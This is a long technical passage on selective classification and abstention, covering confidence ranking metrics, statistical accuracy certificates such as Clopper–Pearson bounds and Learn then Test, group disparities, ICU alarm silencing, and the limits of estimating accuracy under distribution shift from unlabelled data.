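In the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error but barely reduced the gap. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain cases as the network learns, reduced the gap a little. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most, though this requires training and running all five. Part of that improvement may come from more accurate predictions rather than better ranking, because the average gap also depends on overall accuracy.

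A developer can check whether better ranking is possible by training a second model to predict the classifier's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the classifier's confidence scores do, those scores leave out useful information. Rabanser and Papernot trained such a model on the internal features of ResNet-18. On the photographs with 100 labels, the second model's advantage over plain softmax grew considerably as the classifier trained, and temperature scaling did not prevent this. Its advantage over the ensemble stayed near zero.

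Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that recalibration can make abstention worse, while Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve it. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the conflict to differences in how recalibration methods rank cases by confidence. With many labels, temperature scaling reorders a few cases, which sometimes improves abstention slightly. Histogram binning gives every case in a bin the same score, so the choice of which of them to abstain on becomes random. Vector scaling reorders more cases but can put them in a worse order. Methods that act during training also change the classifier's answers, which makes their effect on ranking hard to isolate.

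Rabanser's thesis recommends binning and vector scaling to improve the ranking of predictions by confidence, but Rabanser's paper with Papernot advises against using either for selective classification, citing a 2024 study in which both methods consistently lowered AUROC.

### What AURC and AUGRC reward

Researchers who compare confidence scores usually want one number for the whole curve. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose replacing it with AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized". AUGRC averages the share of all cases that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong, which is coverage times selective risk:

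$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 \text{risk}(c)\,dc \qquad\qquad \text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 c \cdot \text{risk}(c)\,dc$$

Lower is better for both. AUGRC also has a simple formula in terms of accuracy *a* and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the example with its original two groups, breaking ties at random, the results are:

| Confidence scores | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
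|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.73 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 0.94 for every case | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Ideal ranking | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

AURC and AUGRC both improve with accuracy as well as ranking, but AURC penalizes confident errors much more heavily. At low coverage the classifier answers few cases, so one error among them makes the selective risk very high. If the most confident of 200 answers is wrong, that error adds 0.029 to AURC, more than the total for the example. An error halfway down the list adds about 0.0035, less than an eighth as much. For AUGRC, the top error counts only twice as much as the middle one.

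On a set of photographs with ten labels, Traub and colleagues found that one method scored better on AURC than another that had both higher accuracy and better ranking. The difference came from a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods, especially when some labels are wrong. A developer who has already chosen a threshold needs neither measure. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for that case, and the example's selective risk of 1.7% at 60% coverage is easier to act on than an average that includes thresholds the developer won't use.

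### Whether any score beats plain softmax

Researchers have proposed many replacements for softmax confidence. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. Their image datasets ranged from wildlife photographs to tissue samples and included altered images and unfamiliar subtypes. None of the published alternatives beat softmax overall, if softmax includes a variant that averages 50 runs of the network with random parts switched off. This variant often did slightly better than a single run.

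The overall result has some exceptions. On wildlife photographs, plain softmax had an AURC of 0.062 (lower is better), while three specialized methods scored between 0.096 and 0.143. But on tissue samples, two of those three methods beat softmax, scoring 0.004 and 0.005 against its 0.010. Methods designed to spot unfamiliar inputs did better when the images belonged to none of the known categories, and usually did worse otherwise.

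Jaeger and colleagues also found that very confident softmax scores often round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For one large network sorting photographs into ten classes, AUROC was 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit precision. A developer can fix the rounding without new labels or training, so it is worth checking before trying another method.

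More recent work has not produced a clear successor to softmax. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still treats it as the standard baseline. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews careful comparisons in which elaborate alternatives rarely did better, and a benchmark on medical images from changed conditions in which no score was always best. Ensembles did improve on plain softmax in Rabanser's results, but Jaeger and colleagues had not included ensembles of separately trained networks. For most developers, softmax at adequate precision is a sensible starting point, and an ensemble is worth testing if they have the resources.

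### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

An abstention rule that improves average accuracy can still harm some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets where a misleading clue usually points to the right label. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Most patients with this condition already have a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

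To see the mechanism, put every answer on a scale of confidence where zero is a coin toss, and give wrong answers a minus sign. Jones and colleagues call this number the margin. A threshold removes the cases near zero on both sides, leaving confident right answers at one end and confident wrong answers at the other. Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier answers only when confidence is at least 1:

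| Group | Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy above the threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| C | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstention helps group A more than group B, so the gap between them widens from 24 to 27 points. In group C, most of the confident answers are wrong, and abstention lowers accuracy. If 90% of cases came from A and 10% from C, overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 91%, and a developer who looked only at the overall curve would miss the decline in C. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric margin distributions that meet a mild condition on their shape, accuracy rises with the threshold in groups where it starts above 50% and falls in groups where it starts below.

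On real data, accuracy in the worst group fell as a classifier abstained more when the task was to recognize hair colour in photographs of faces. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

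Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that is applied before anyone sets a threshold. They trained the classifiers to minimize error in whichever group was doing worst, which made accuracy more even across groups. Abstention then improved accuracy in the worst group on all five datasets. This training requires knowing each case's group, information developers often lack. Checking the result also requires labelled cases from every group, and a sample of 200 may contain very few from a small group.

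In the table, the classifier also sends two thirds of the cases in groups B and C to a person, but only about half of those in group A. This may protect people in B and C if the reviewers are good and quick, or make them wait longer if the reviewers are not. Jones and colleagues leave open how to weigh this difference.

### The limit set by ambiguous inputs

Some errors remain whatever the classifier, score or threshold. Two lesions can look identical in a photograph when only one of them is malignant. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability of the most likely label given the input *x*. Brom and Weigang prove that for any classifier and any rule for accepting cases,

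$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \text{accepted}) \le E[m(X) \mid \text{accepted}]$$

Suppose the most likely label is right for 99.5% of the clearest half of photographs, 97% of the next 30% and 70% of the rest. The highest possible accuracy is then 99.5% at 50% coverage, 98.6% at 80% and about 93% at full coverage. No threshold could achieve 99.8% accuracy, however many labelled cases the developer used to choose it.

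Rabanser and Papernot's ideal ranking does not account for this limit, since it is based on a perfect score that could identify every error in advance. Some of the 1.7-point gap in the example may therefore be impossible to close, because the two confident errors might both be lesions that no one could classify from a photograph. Raising the limit requires more information, such as a second image or the patient's history, or a coarser question, such as whether the lesion needs a biopsy instead of which disease it is.

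## How many labels an accuracy guarantee needs

With a threshold of 0.95, the developer's classifier accepted 120 of the 200 cases and got 2 of them wrong, an accuracy of 98.3%. Another 120 accepted cases from the same hospital might contain no errors, or five. A certificate accounts for this variation by guaranteeing, at a stated confidence level, that selective risk is below a target. We assume for now that future cases come from the same population as the sample. A certificate then requires far fewer labels than the roughly ten million needed to certify calibration error.

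### The exact bound for one threshold

Suppose the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the sample, and let *r* be the true selective risk. Each accepted case is then like the toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability *r*. The probability of at most *k* errors among *n* accepted cases is

$$F(k;\,n,\,r) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, r^{i} (1-r)^{n-i}$$

The higher the true risk, the less likely it is that the sample contains so few errors. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the risk *u* at which this probability has fallen to a chosen level *δ*:

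$$F(k;\,n,\,u) = \delta$$

With *δ* = 0.05, this gives a one-sided 95% bound. It is wrong only when the true risk is above *u*, which requires a sample with so few errors that the chance of seeing that few was less than 5%. Whatever the true risk is, at most 5% of samples have so few errors.

For 2 errors in 120 cases, the bound is about 5.2%, so the developer narrowly fails to certify 95% accuracy, even though the observed accuracy is 98.3%. If the true risk were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing at most 2 errors would be just under 5.8% (0.2% for none, 1.3% for one and 4.2% for two). With one error instead of two, the bound would have been 3.9%, and the developer could have certified 95% accuracy.

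The formula is simplest when the sample contains no errors, because only the first term remains:

$$(1-u)^n = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-u)}$$

Certifying 95% accuracy therefore takes at least 59 accepted cases, all of them right, and certifying 99% takes 299. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: with no errors in *n* cases, the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Every error in the sample raises the requirement:

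| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases for 95% accuracy | For 98% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 523 | 1,049 |

These figures count only accepted cases. At 60% coverage, a random sample needs about 520 cases to yield 313 above the threshold. But a developer who has already set the threshold can run the classifier on unlabelled cases first and label only those it accepts.

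### Why the usual formula fails on small samples

Many people compute error bars from a normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed error rate *r̂*. The one-sided 95% version is

$$\hat{r} + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})}{n}}$$

For 2 errors in 120 cases, the formula gives a bound of 3.6%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the sample certifies 96% accuracy. The formula estimates uncertainty from the errors in the sample, so a sample with unusually few errors also makes the uncertainty look too small. When there are no errors, the standard error is zero and so is the bound on the risk. For a classifier whose true risk is 5%, the formula gives a bound below 5% whenever a sample of 120 contains three errors or fewer. That happens 14% of the time, nearly three times the stated rate.

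Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem in simulations with accuracies between 0 and 1. With 100 cases, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a better approximation, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide for everyday use. That is sensible advice for estimating accuracy, but a certificate's failure rate has to stay below the stated level. The Wilson bound for the developer's sample is 4.9%, which would narrowly certify 95% accuracy, but a classifier with a true risk of 5% would pass this test 5.8% of the time.

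Other valid bounds are looser. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any error measure between 0 and 1, gives 12.8% for the same sample. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compared nine families of bounds and found those of the Hoeffding type nearly useless for limits below 20% with 134 calibration cases. Basu's guarantees apply to coverage times selective risk, the quantity that AUGRC averages, rather than to selective risk itself. A classifier that accepts a tenth of cases and gets half of those wrong scores 5% on that measure, though its selective risk is 50%.

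### Why trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee

The exact bound assumes that the developer chose the threshold without using the sample's labels. Most developers instead try many thresholds on the sample and keep the lowest one that looks accurate enough, which favours thresholds that look accurate by chance. If 20 thresholds each had a true risk just above the target and an independent 5% chance of passing anyway, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Thresholds tried on one sample accept many of the same examples, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

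One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide *δ* by the number of thresholds. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) applies it with every confidence score in the calibration sample as a candidate threshold. With 200 candidates, each test must meet a level of 0.00025 instead of 0.05, so certifying 95% accuracy takes at least 162 accepted cases without an error instead of 59.

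The developer can also choose the threshold on one part of the sample and certify it on the rest, with no correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which applies such guarantees to the checking of mathematical answers, proves that both methods are valid. But when labels are scarce, splitting leaves few cases for certification. If the developer certified the threshold on half of the 200 cases, only about 60 would fall above it, and a single error among them would rule out a 95% certificate. At the sample's error rate, 60 cases contain no errors only about 36% of the time.

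### Selection with guaranteed risk

A search can also reduce the number of thresholds it has to test. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method called selection with guaranteed risk, which works by repeated halving:

1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, count the errors above it and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound.
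3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Repeat until the range is used up, then report the last threshold with its bound.

A sample of *m* cases takes about log₂ *m* steps, and *δ* is divided equally among them. For 200 cases there are 8 steps, so each bound has a failure probability of 0.00625. If one step tested the 0.95 threshold, the bound for its 2 errors in 120 cases would be 7.3% instead of 5.2%. Correcting for 200 candidates would raise the bound much more.

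Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on small photographs in ten categories. They used about 5,000 cases to choose the threshold and 5,000 to check it, and set *δ* to 0.001. For a target risk of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test cases and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

Their proof has a gap because it assumes each threshold was fixed beforehand. After the first step, the choice of threshold depends on errors counted in the same sample, so dividing *δ* by the number of steps may not fully account for the search. This seems to matter little in practice. When Brom and Weigang tested the method on typed decision models, its thresholds missed the target in at most 0.4% of calibration samples. The method was too conservative for some models. With a target of 99%, it let two versions of Laya each answer about one English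 request in 1,000.

### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, from a 2021 paper of the same name, *Learn then Test*, can avoid the correction altogether if the developer fixes the order of the tests in advance. In the version that Brom and Weigang use, it works as follows:

1. Before looking at any labels, list the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest.
2. At each threshold, suppose that the true risk equals the limit *α*, and compute the probability *F*(*k*; *n*, *α*) of seeing as few errors as the sample contains. This is the p-value.
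3. If the p-value is at most *δ*, the threshold passes, and the test moves on to the next one down.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The method skips thresholds so high that even an error-free sample could not pass.

Each test can use the full 5%, even though the procedure may try many thresholds, because it stops at the first failure. It can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If that threshold fails, no later one is tested, so none can pass by luck.

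Suppose the developer had listed three thresholds before collecting the 200 cases: 0.95 (2 errors in 120), 0.86 (8 in 160) and 0.78 (12 in 200). The outcome depends on the accuracy target:

| Target accuracy | p-value at 0.95 | At 0.86 | At 0.78 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0003 | 0.017 | 0.032 | Answer all cases |
| 93% | 0.008 | 0.20 | Not tested | Answer above 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.058 | Not tested | Not tested | No certificate |

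So the developer's sample can support a useful guarantee, though a weaker one than the observed accuracies suggest. The whole classifier's observed accuracy is 94%, but the sample only guarantees 90%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that guarantees of this kind hold however good or bad the underlying model is. A classifier that ranks cases poorly will have few or no cases certified. Testing thresholds in a fixed order can certify many more cases. On a dataset of requests to voice assistants with a 10% limit, Basu certified 94% of cases this way, compared with 74% when correcting the bound for all the thresholds.

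The method can also fail if it tests thresholds in a bad order. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tried starting from the strictest setting, which acted on no cases. This gave the procedure no evidence, so it stopped at its first step in 15 of 18 runs. The rule to skip thresholds with too few cases prevents this.

### How often uncertified thresholds fail

Brom and Weigang compared Learn then Test with the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold whose accuracy in the sample meets the target. They treated a fixed set of requests (2,000 per language in the main tests) as the whole population, so they knew the true accuracy at every threshold. They drew thousands of calibration samples from that set, used each method to choose a threshold from each sample, and counted how often the threshold's true accuracy was below the target. A method violated the guarantee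 if this happened in clearly more than 5% of the samples.

Across 190 such evaluations, thresholds chosen by sample accuracy broke the promise in 147 and Learn then Test in none. The table gives the averages:

| Model | Evaluations | Failure rate, sample accuracy | Failure rate, Learn then Test | Answers per 1,000, sample accuracy | Answers per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
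| Laya as released | 82 | 48% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya with further training | 90 | 32% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

Failure rates near one half are expected, because the search stops as soon as the sample accuracy reaches the target, and at that point the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it. In the remaining evaluations, the target was often so easy that almost any threshold would have met it.

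Learn then Test has low failure rates partly because a sample that certifies no threshold counts as meeting the guarantee. With 250 calibration cases and a 99% target, none of the methods that use a bound could certify a threshold for any model. Choosing by sample accuracy still produced thresholds, but 50% to 65% of them fell short of the target.

The comparison also ensures that the samples match the population, which no real deployment can do. When Brom and Weigang applied the thresholds to about 3,000 further requests per language from the same benchmark, Learn then Test's guarantee failed in two of six cases. In the worse case, the model was about one percentage point less accurate on the new requests, and a 99% guarantee failed in 30% of the samples.

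### The chance of getting a certificate

A good classifier can fail to get a certificate simply because its sample contained an extra error. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call the chance of success "availability" and show how to compute it before collecting any labels. Let *e*\* be the largest number of errors that still allows a certificate for *n* accepted cases. If the true risk is *r*, then

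$$\text{availability} = F(e^{*};\,n,\,r)$$

For 120 accepted cases and a 95% target, *e*\* is 1. If the developer's true risk is 1 in 60, as in the sample, the availability is 40%, so the certificate was more likely to fail than pass even if the classifier is 98.3% accurate. With 181 accepted cases, four errors are allowed and the availability rises to 81%. If the target is 98%, reaching 80% availability takes roughly 10,000 accepted cases, because 98.3% accuracy is hard to distinguish from 98%.

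Certifying several groups separately also costs more. A hospital might want a guarantee for each type of lesion, with at most a 5% chance that any of the certificates is wrong. Priye and colleagues divide that 5% equally between the groups. For an error limit of 10% and an 80% chance of certifying any given group, they report these requirements:

| Groups | True error rate | Accepted cases needed per group |
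|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Going from one group to fifty multiplies the number of cases needed per group by 2.5 and raises the total from 179 to 22,500. Raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% has a much larger effect per group, because it cuts the margin from five percentage points to one. The number of cases grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin five times smaller takes at least 25 times as many. Fifty groups at 9% need about 670,000 accepted cases in total. A developer in that position would do better to improve the classifier, raise the threshold or accept a weaker target than to buy labels.

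Merging small groups makes certificates easier to get but hides differences between the groups. Priye and colleagues developed a method for choosing which groups to merge. On simulated data, it raised average coverage by 6 percentage points compared with merging them into groups of similar size. An alternative based on random groupings came within about 2 points, and their method did no better in at least half of the comparisons.

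Rare classes are the hardest to certify. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, using a system that sends uncertain cases to a lawyer. The target was an error rate below 5% for each outcome. With about 25 calibration cases of the "no violation" outcome, the error rate exceeded 5% in 46% of trials. Saka says that 25 cases without an error give an upper bound of 7% on the error rate, but the exact formula gives 11.3%, so no result from 25 cases could have certified 5%. A larger test had about 75 such cases, and the error rate still exceeded 5% in 46% of trials. Even if the system had sent none of the 75 to a lawyer, a single error would have ruled out certification, because certifying 5% with one error takes 93 cases.

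The same difficulty would arise with the skin-lesion classifier. If 6% of lesions are malignant, a random sample has to include nearly 1,000 lesions to contain 59 malignant ones. With fewer than 59, the developer can't certify that the classifier recognizes 95% of cancers, even if it recognizes every one in the sample.

### Silencing alarms in intensive care

Syed and Yasaei studied 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, of which 71% were false. Their system silences alarms that it classifies as false with high confidence, and keeps the others or sends them to a person for review. They wanted to certify that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine.

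The rule for silencing had two thresholds, one on the probability that the alarm was genuine and one on signal quality. Syed and Yasaei listed 885 combinations and applied the Bonferroni correction, which raises the minimum number of error-free silenced alarms needed for a certificate from 59 to 191. When they chose a combination on one set of alarms and checked it on another, only 1 of 15 runs produced a certificate. They then also used the first set to choose how many combinations to consider, and 8 of 15 runs produced one. The chosen lists had between 3 and 59 combinations and did not use signal quality. Syed and Yasaei devised this approach after seeing the long list fail, so the improvement needs confirmation on other data, though a fixed list of 30 combinations did almost as well, with certificates in 7 of 15 runs.

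They estimate that with all 885 combinations, certifying the 5% limit in every run would take about 4,000 labelled alarms, and a 10% limit would take about 800. They had 1,555. Dropping the correction did not solve the problem, because thresholds chosen with an exact but uncorrected bound still exceeded the 5% limit on new data in 3 of 14 runs. Thresholds chosen by the observed error rate exceeded it in two thirds of the runs.

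### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one population and one frozen system. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* lists every stage its guarantee covers, from generating candidate answers to selecting one. If the developer changes any stage after certification, such as the prompt, the image processing or the model version, the certificate no longer covers the system in use. The developer must also fix the rule in advance. For certificates by group, Priye and colleagues require the confidence score, the groups, the order of the thresholds and the population to be chosen before anyone draws the certification sample.

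The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. Syed and Yasaei's alarms came from 2,260 recordings, so many of them shared a patient and a device, and ten alarms from one patient provide less evidence than ten from different patients. They reached the same decisions when they repeated the analysis by resampling whole recordings, but they treat that check as approximate. A developer with several photographs of each lesion has the same problem and can avoid it by using one photograph per patient.

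The guaranteed accuracy is only an average over accepted cases. Although the 5% limit held overall, 7.5% of the silenced alarms without a usable pulse signal were genuine. The average also doesn't show what share of genuine alarms the system silences, which a doctor would probably care about more. Under the 5% limit, that share was 2.4% (105 of 4,323). It rose to 16% (690) under a 10% limit because the system silenced many more alarms in total.

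The 95% confidence level applies to the certification method, not to any one certificate. If a company certifies 100 classifiers on separate samples, on average up to five may miss their targets, and the company won't know which ones.

Some methods offer a weaker guarantee that holds only on average over calibration samples. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves one for selective classifiers. The proof must account for cases where raising the threshold increases selective risk by removing correct answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, control the expected error rate in a batch of machine-generated labels. On difficult mathematics problems with a 5% target, their method had an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 11.3% for the baseline. An average guarantee suits a company that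 labels many batches, since good and bad batches average out. A certificate is more useful to a hospital that sets one threshold from one sample, because an average guarantee allows that threshold to miss the target if other samples would have given better thresholds.

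## Why unlabelled data cannot settle accuracy in a new domain

To rely on a certificate at the second hospital, the developer must assume that deployment cases behave like the sample. The second hospital has plenty of images but no labels. However many images there are, the developer cannot use them to determine how accurate the classifier will be there without an assumption about how labels depend on inputs.

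### One set of inputs, many possible accuracies

Suppose that inputs come in only two kinds, *a* and *b*. In the source domain, classes 0 and 1 are equally common, and *a* occurs in 90% of class 0 and 30% of class 1. The classifier answers 0 on *a* and 1 on *b*. In 200 typical source cases:

| Input | Class 0 | Class 1 | Classifier's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 90 | 30 | 0 | 75% |
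| *b* | 10 | 70 | 1 | 87.5% |

Overall, the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the deployment domain, 80% of inputs are *a*, up from 60%. We assume the developer knows these figures exactly, so sample size is not an issue. Accuracy in the deployment domain depends on why *a* became more common.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. The classifier is still right on 75% of *a* and 87.5% of *b*, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.875, or 77.5%.

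Under label shift, the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. The classifier is therefore still right on 90% of class 0 and 70% of class 1. If class 0 now makes up a share *π* of cases, the classifier predicts class 0 for a share 0.9*π* + 0.3(1 − *π*) of them. That share is 0.8, so *π* is 5/6 and the accuracy is 86.7%.

Under conditional shift, the probability of each label given the input changes. If nothing restricts the change, every *a* could belong to class 0 and every *b* to class 1, and the classifier would always be right. The labels could also be reversed, in which case it would always be wrong.

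| Assumption | Class 0 among *a* | Class 1 among *b* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 75% | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Label shift | 93.8% | 58.3% | 86.7% |
| None | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

The unlabelled data are identical in every row. Confidence scores can't distinguish the rows either, because they are computed from the inputs. If the classifier reports 0.75 on *a* and 0.875 on *b*, it is calibrated in the source domain, and its mean confidence in the deployment domain is 0.775. This matches its accuracy under covariate shift but is nine points too low under label shift. The developer predicted 92% accuracy at the second hospital by averaging confidence, so that prediction also relied on an assumption about the type of shift.

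### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the example is typical. Suppose someone knows the source domain completely, both inputs and labels, and also knows exactly how often each input occurs in deployment. They can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if their assumptions leave just one possibility for how labels depend on inputs in deployment. With two labels, the argument goes as follows:

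1. If only one possibility remains, accuracy follows by averaging over the deployment inputs, as in the first two rows of the table.
2. Otherwise, at least two possibilities remain. Call them *p* and *q*, and suppose they give label 1 different probabilities on some inputs that occur in deployment.
3. Construct a classifier that answers 0 on inputs where *p* gives label 1 the higher probability, and 1 where *q* does.
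4. On all these inputs, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under *p* than under *q*. Its overall error rates therefore differ by

$$\sum_x P_T(x)\,\bigl|\,p(1 \mid x) - q(1 \mid x)\,\bigr| > 0$$

where *P*ₜ(*x*) is the frequency of input *x* in deployment. The available data are the same under both possibilities, so any method returns the same estimate for both and must be wrong about at least one.

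Garg and colleagues conclude that measuring accuracy without labels is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. If a method could measure any classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data, a developer could use it to compare two classifiers that differ only in the label they give input *a*. The more accurate classifier would be the one that gives *a* its more common label. Repeating this for every input would produce the best possible classifier without any labels from the new domain.

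A classifier's accuracy can be the same under different assumptions without contradicting the theorem. If *a* had occurred in 80% of class 0 and 20% of class 1, the example's classifier would have been right 80% of the time on each input and in each class, so covariate shift and label shift would both give 80%. Garg and colleagues claim that the two assumptions disagree for every classifier in their example with two bell curves. This claim is too strong because of a sign error in their derivation, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. Without any assumption, any classifier's accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

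The same goes for answers above a confidence threshold. The developer can use the second hospital's images to measure the classifier's coverage, the share of cases it would answer, but not its selective risk.

### Importance weighting

If the developer is willing to assume covariate shift or label shift, importance weighting turns the source labels into an estimate for the new domain. Each source case counts more if cases like it are more common in deployment, and less if they are rarer. Under covariate shift the weight depends on the input, and under label shift on the label:

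$$\text{error}_T = E_S\!\left[\frac{P_T(X)}{P_S(X)}\,\mathbf{1}(\hat{Y} \ne Y)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{error}_T = E_S\!\left[\frac{P_T(Y)}{P_S(Y)}\,\mathbf{1}(\hat{Y} \ne Y)\right]$$

Here *S* stands for source, *T* for deployment, and **1** equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The classifier made two kinds of error on the 200 source cases:

| Errors | Cases | Weight, covariate shift | Weighted errors | Weight, label shift | Weighted errors |
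|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* in class 1 | 30 | 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 | 40 | (1/6)/(1/2) = 0.33 | 10 |
| *b* in class 0 | 10 | 0.2/0.4 = 0.50 | 5 | (5/6)/(1/2) = 1.67 | 16.7 |
| Total | 40 | | 45 | | 26.7 |

Dividing by 200 gives error rates of 22.5% and 13.3%, which match the accuracies above. The two assumptions weight the same errors in opposite directions.

Estimating accuracy under covariate shift requires every kind of input in the deployment domain to occur in the source domain. If the second hospital uses an infrared camera and the first never did, the source data contain no images comparable to the second hospital's. Estimating it under label shift requires every deployment label to occur in the source domain, so it fails if the second hospital treats a disease that the first has never treated. The classes must also differ in their inputs. If *a* had made up 60% of both classes, it would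 make up 60% of inputs whatever the mix of labels, and the developer could not solve for *π*.

Overlap can exist and still be too thin to be useful. Suppose phone photographs make up 2% of the source sample and 50% of images at the second hospital. Then 4 of the 200 labelled cases each get a weight of 25, and half the estimate rests on them. A common check, which Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, also uses, is the effective sample size:

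$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this case, the 200 cases provide roughly as much information as 16 from the second hospital. In the example with *a* and *b*, the figure is 171. For real photographs, the developer must also estimate the weights, since no two images are the same. One way is to train a second classifier to tell source images from deployment images and convert its probabilities into ratios.

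The labelled cases may not even represent the source domain. A hospital might know the correct label only for lesions that a doctor chose to biopsy. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) handles this by also dividing each case's weight by the probability that a case like it gets a label. This further assumes that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label, and that labelling is effectively random among cases with the same inputs. The second assumption fails if doctors choose biopsies partly because of something missing from the recorded data.

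### Why the data cannot confirm the assumption

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If 95% of deployment inputs were *a*, no mix of the two classes could explain it, because *a* makes up at most 90% of either class. At 80%, the data fit both label shift and covariate shift. Covariate shift is harder to rule out, because it is compatible with any change in input frequencies as long as every deployment input also occurs in the source domain.

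Accuracy can also change when the inputs don't. If *a* is still at 60%, the covariate shift and label shift assumptions both predict the original 80% accuracy, but the labels that go with each input could have changed without affecting the inputs.

Knowledge from outside the data can support an assumption. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) explains that covariate shift fits cases where the inputs cause the label, and label shift fits cases where the label causes the inputs. A disease causes the appearance of a lesion, so label shift is plausible if the second hospital differs only in receiving more patients with cancer. But if it also uses a different camera that changes how each disease looks in a photograph, label shift fails too.

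A few deployment labels would help much more than extra images. In the example, the class proportions expected under covariate shift and label shift differ most for *b*. Out of 30 labelled deployment cases of *b*, about 26 would belong to class 1 under covariate shift and 17 or 18 under label shift, so a sample of this size would usually be enough to distinguish the two.

### Prediction sets and conformal prediction

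A developer might try to avoid the problem by having the classifier return a prediction set instead of a single label. A prediction set is a list of labels meant to include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability coverage, but we call it the hit rate because "coverage" also means the share of cases that a selective classifier answers.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the 1990s, builds such sets from almost any classifier. Its simplest version works as follows, for a permitted miss rate *α*:

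1. For each of the *n* calibration cases, compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is no higher than that.

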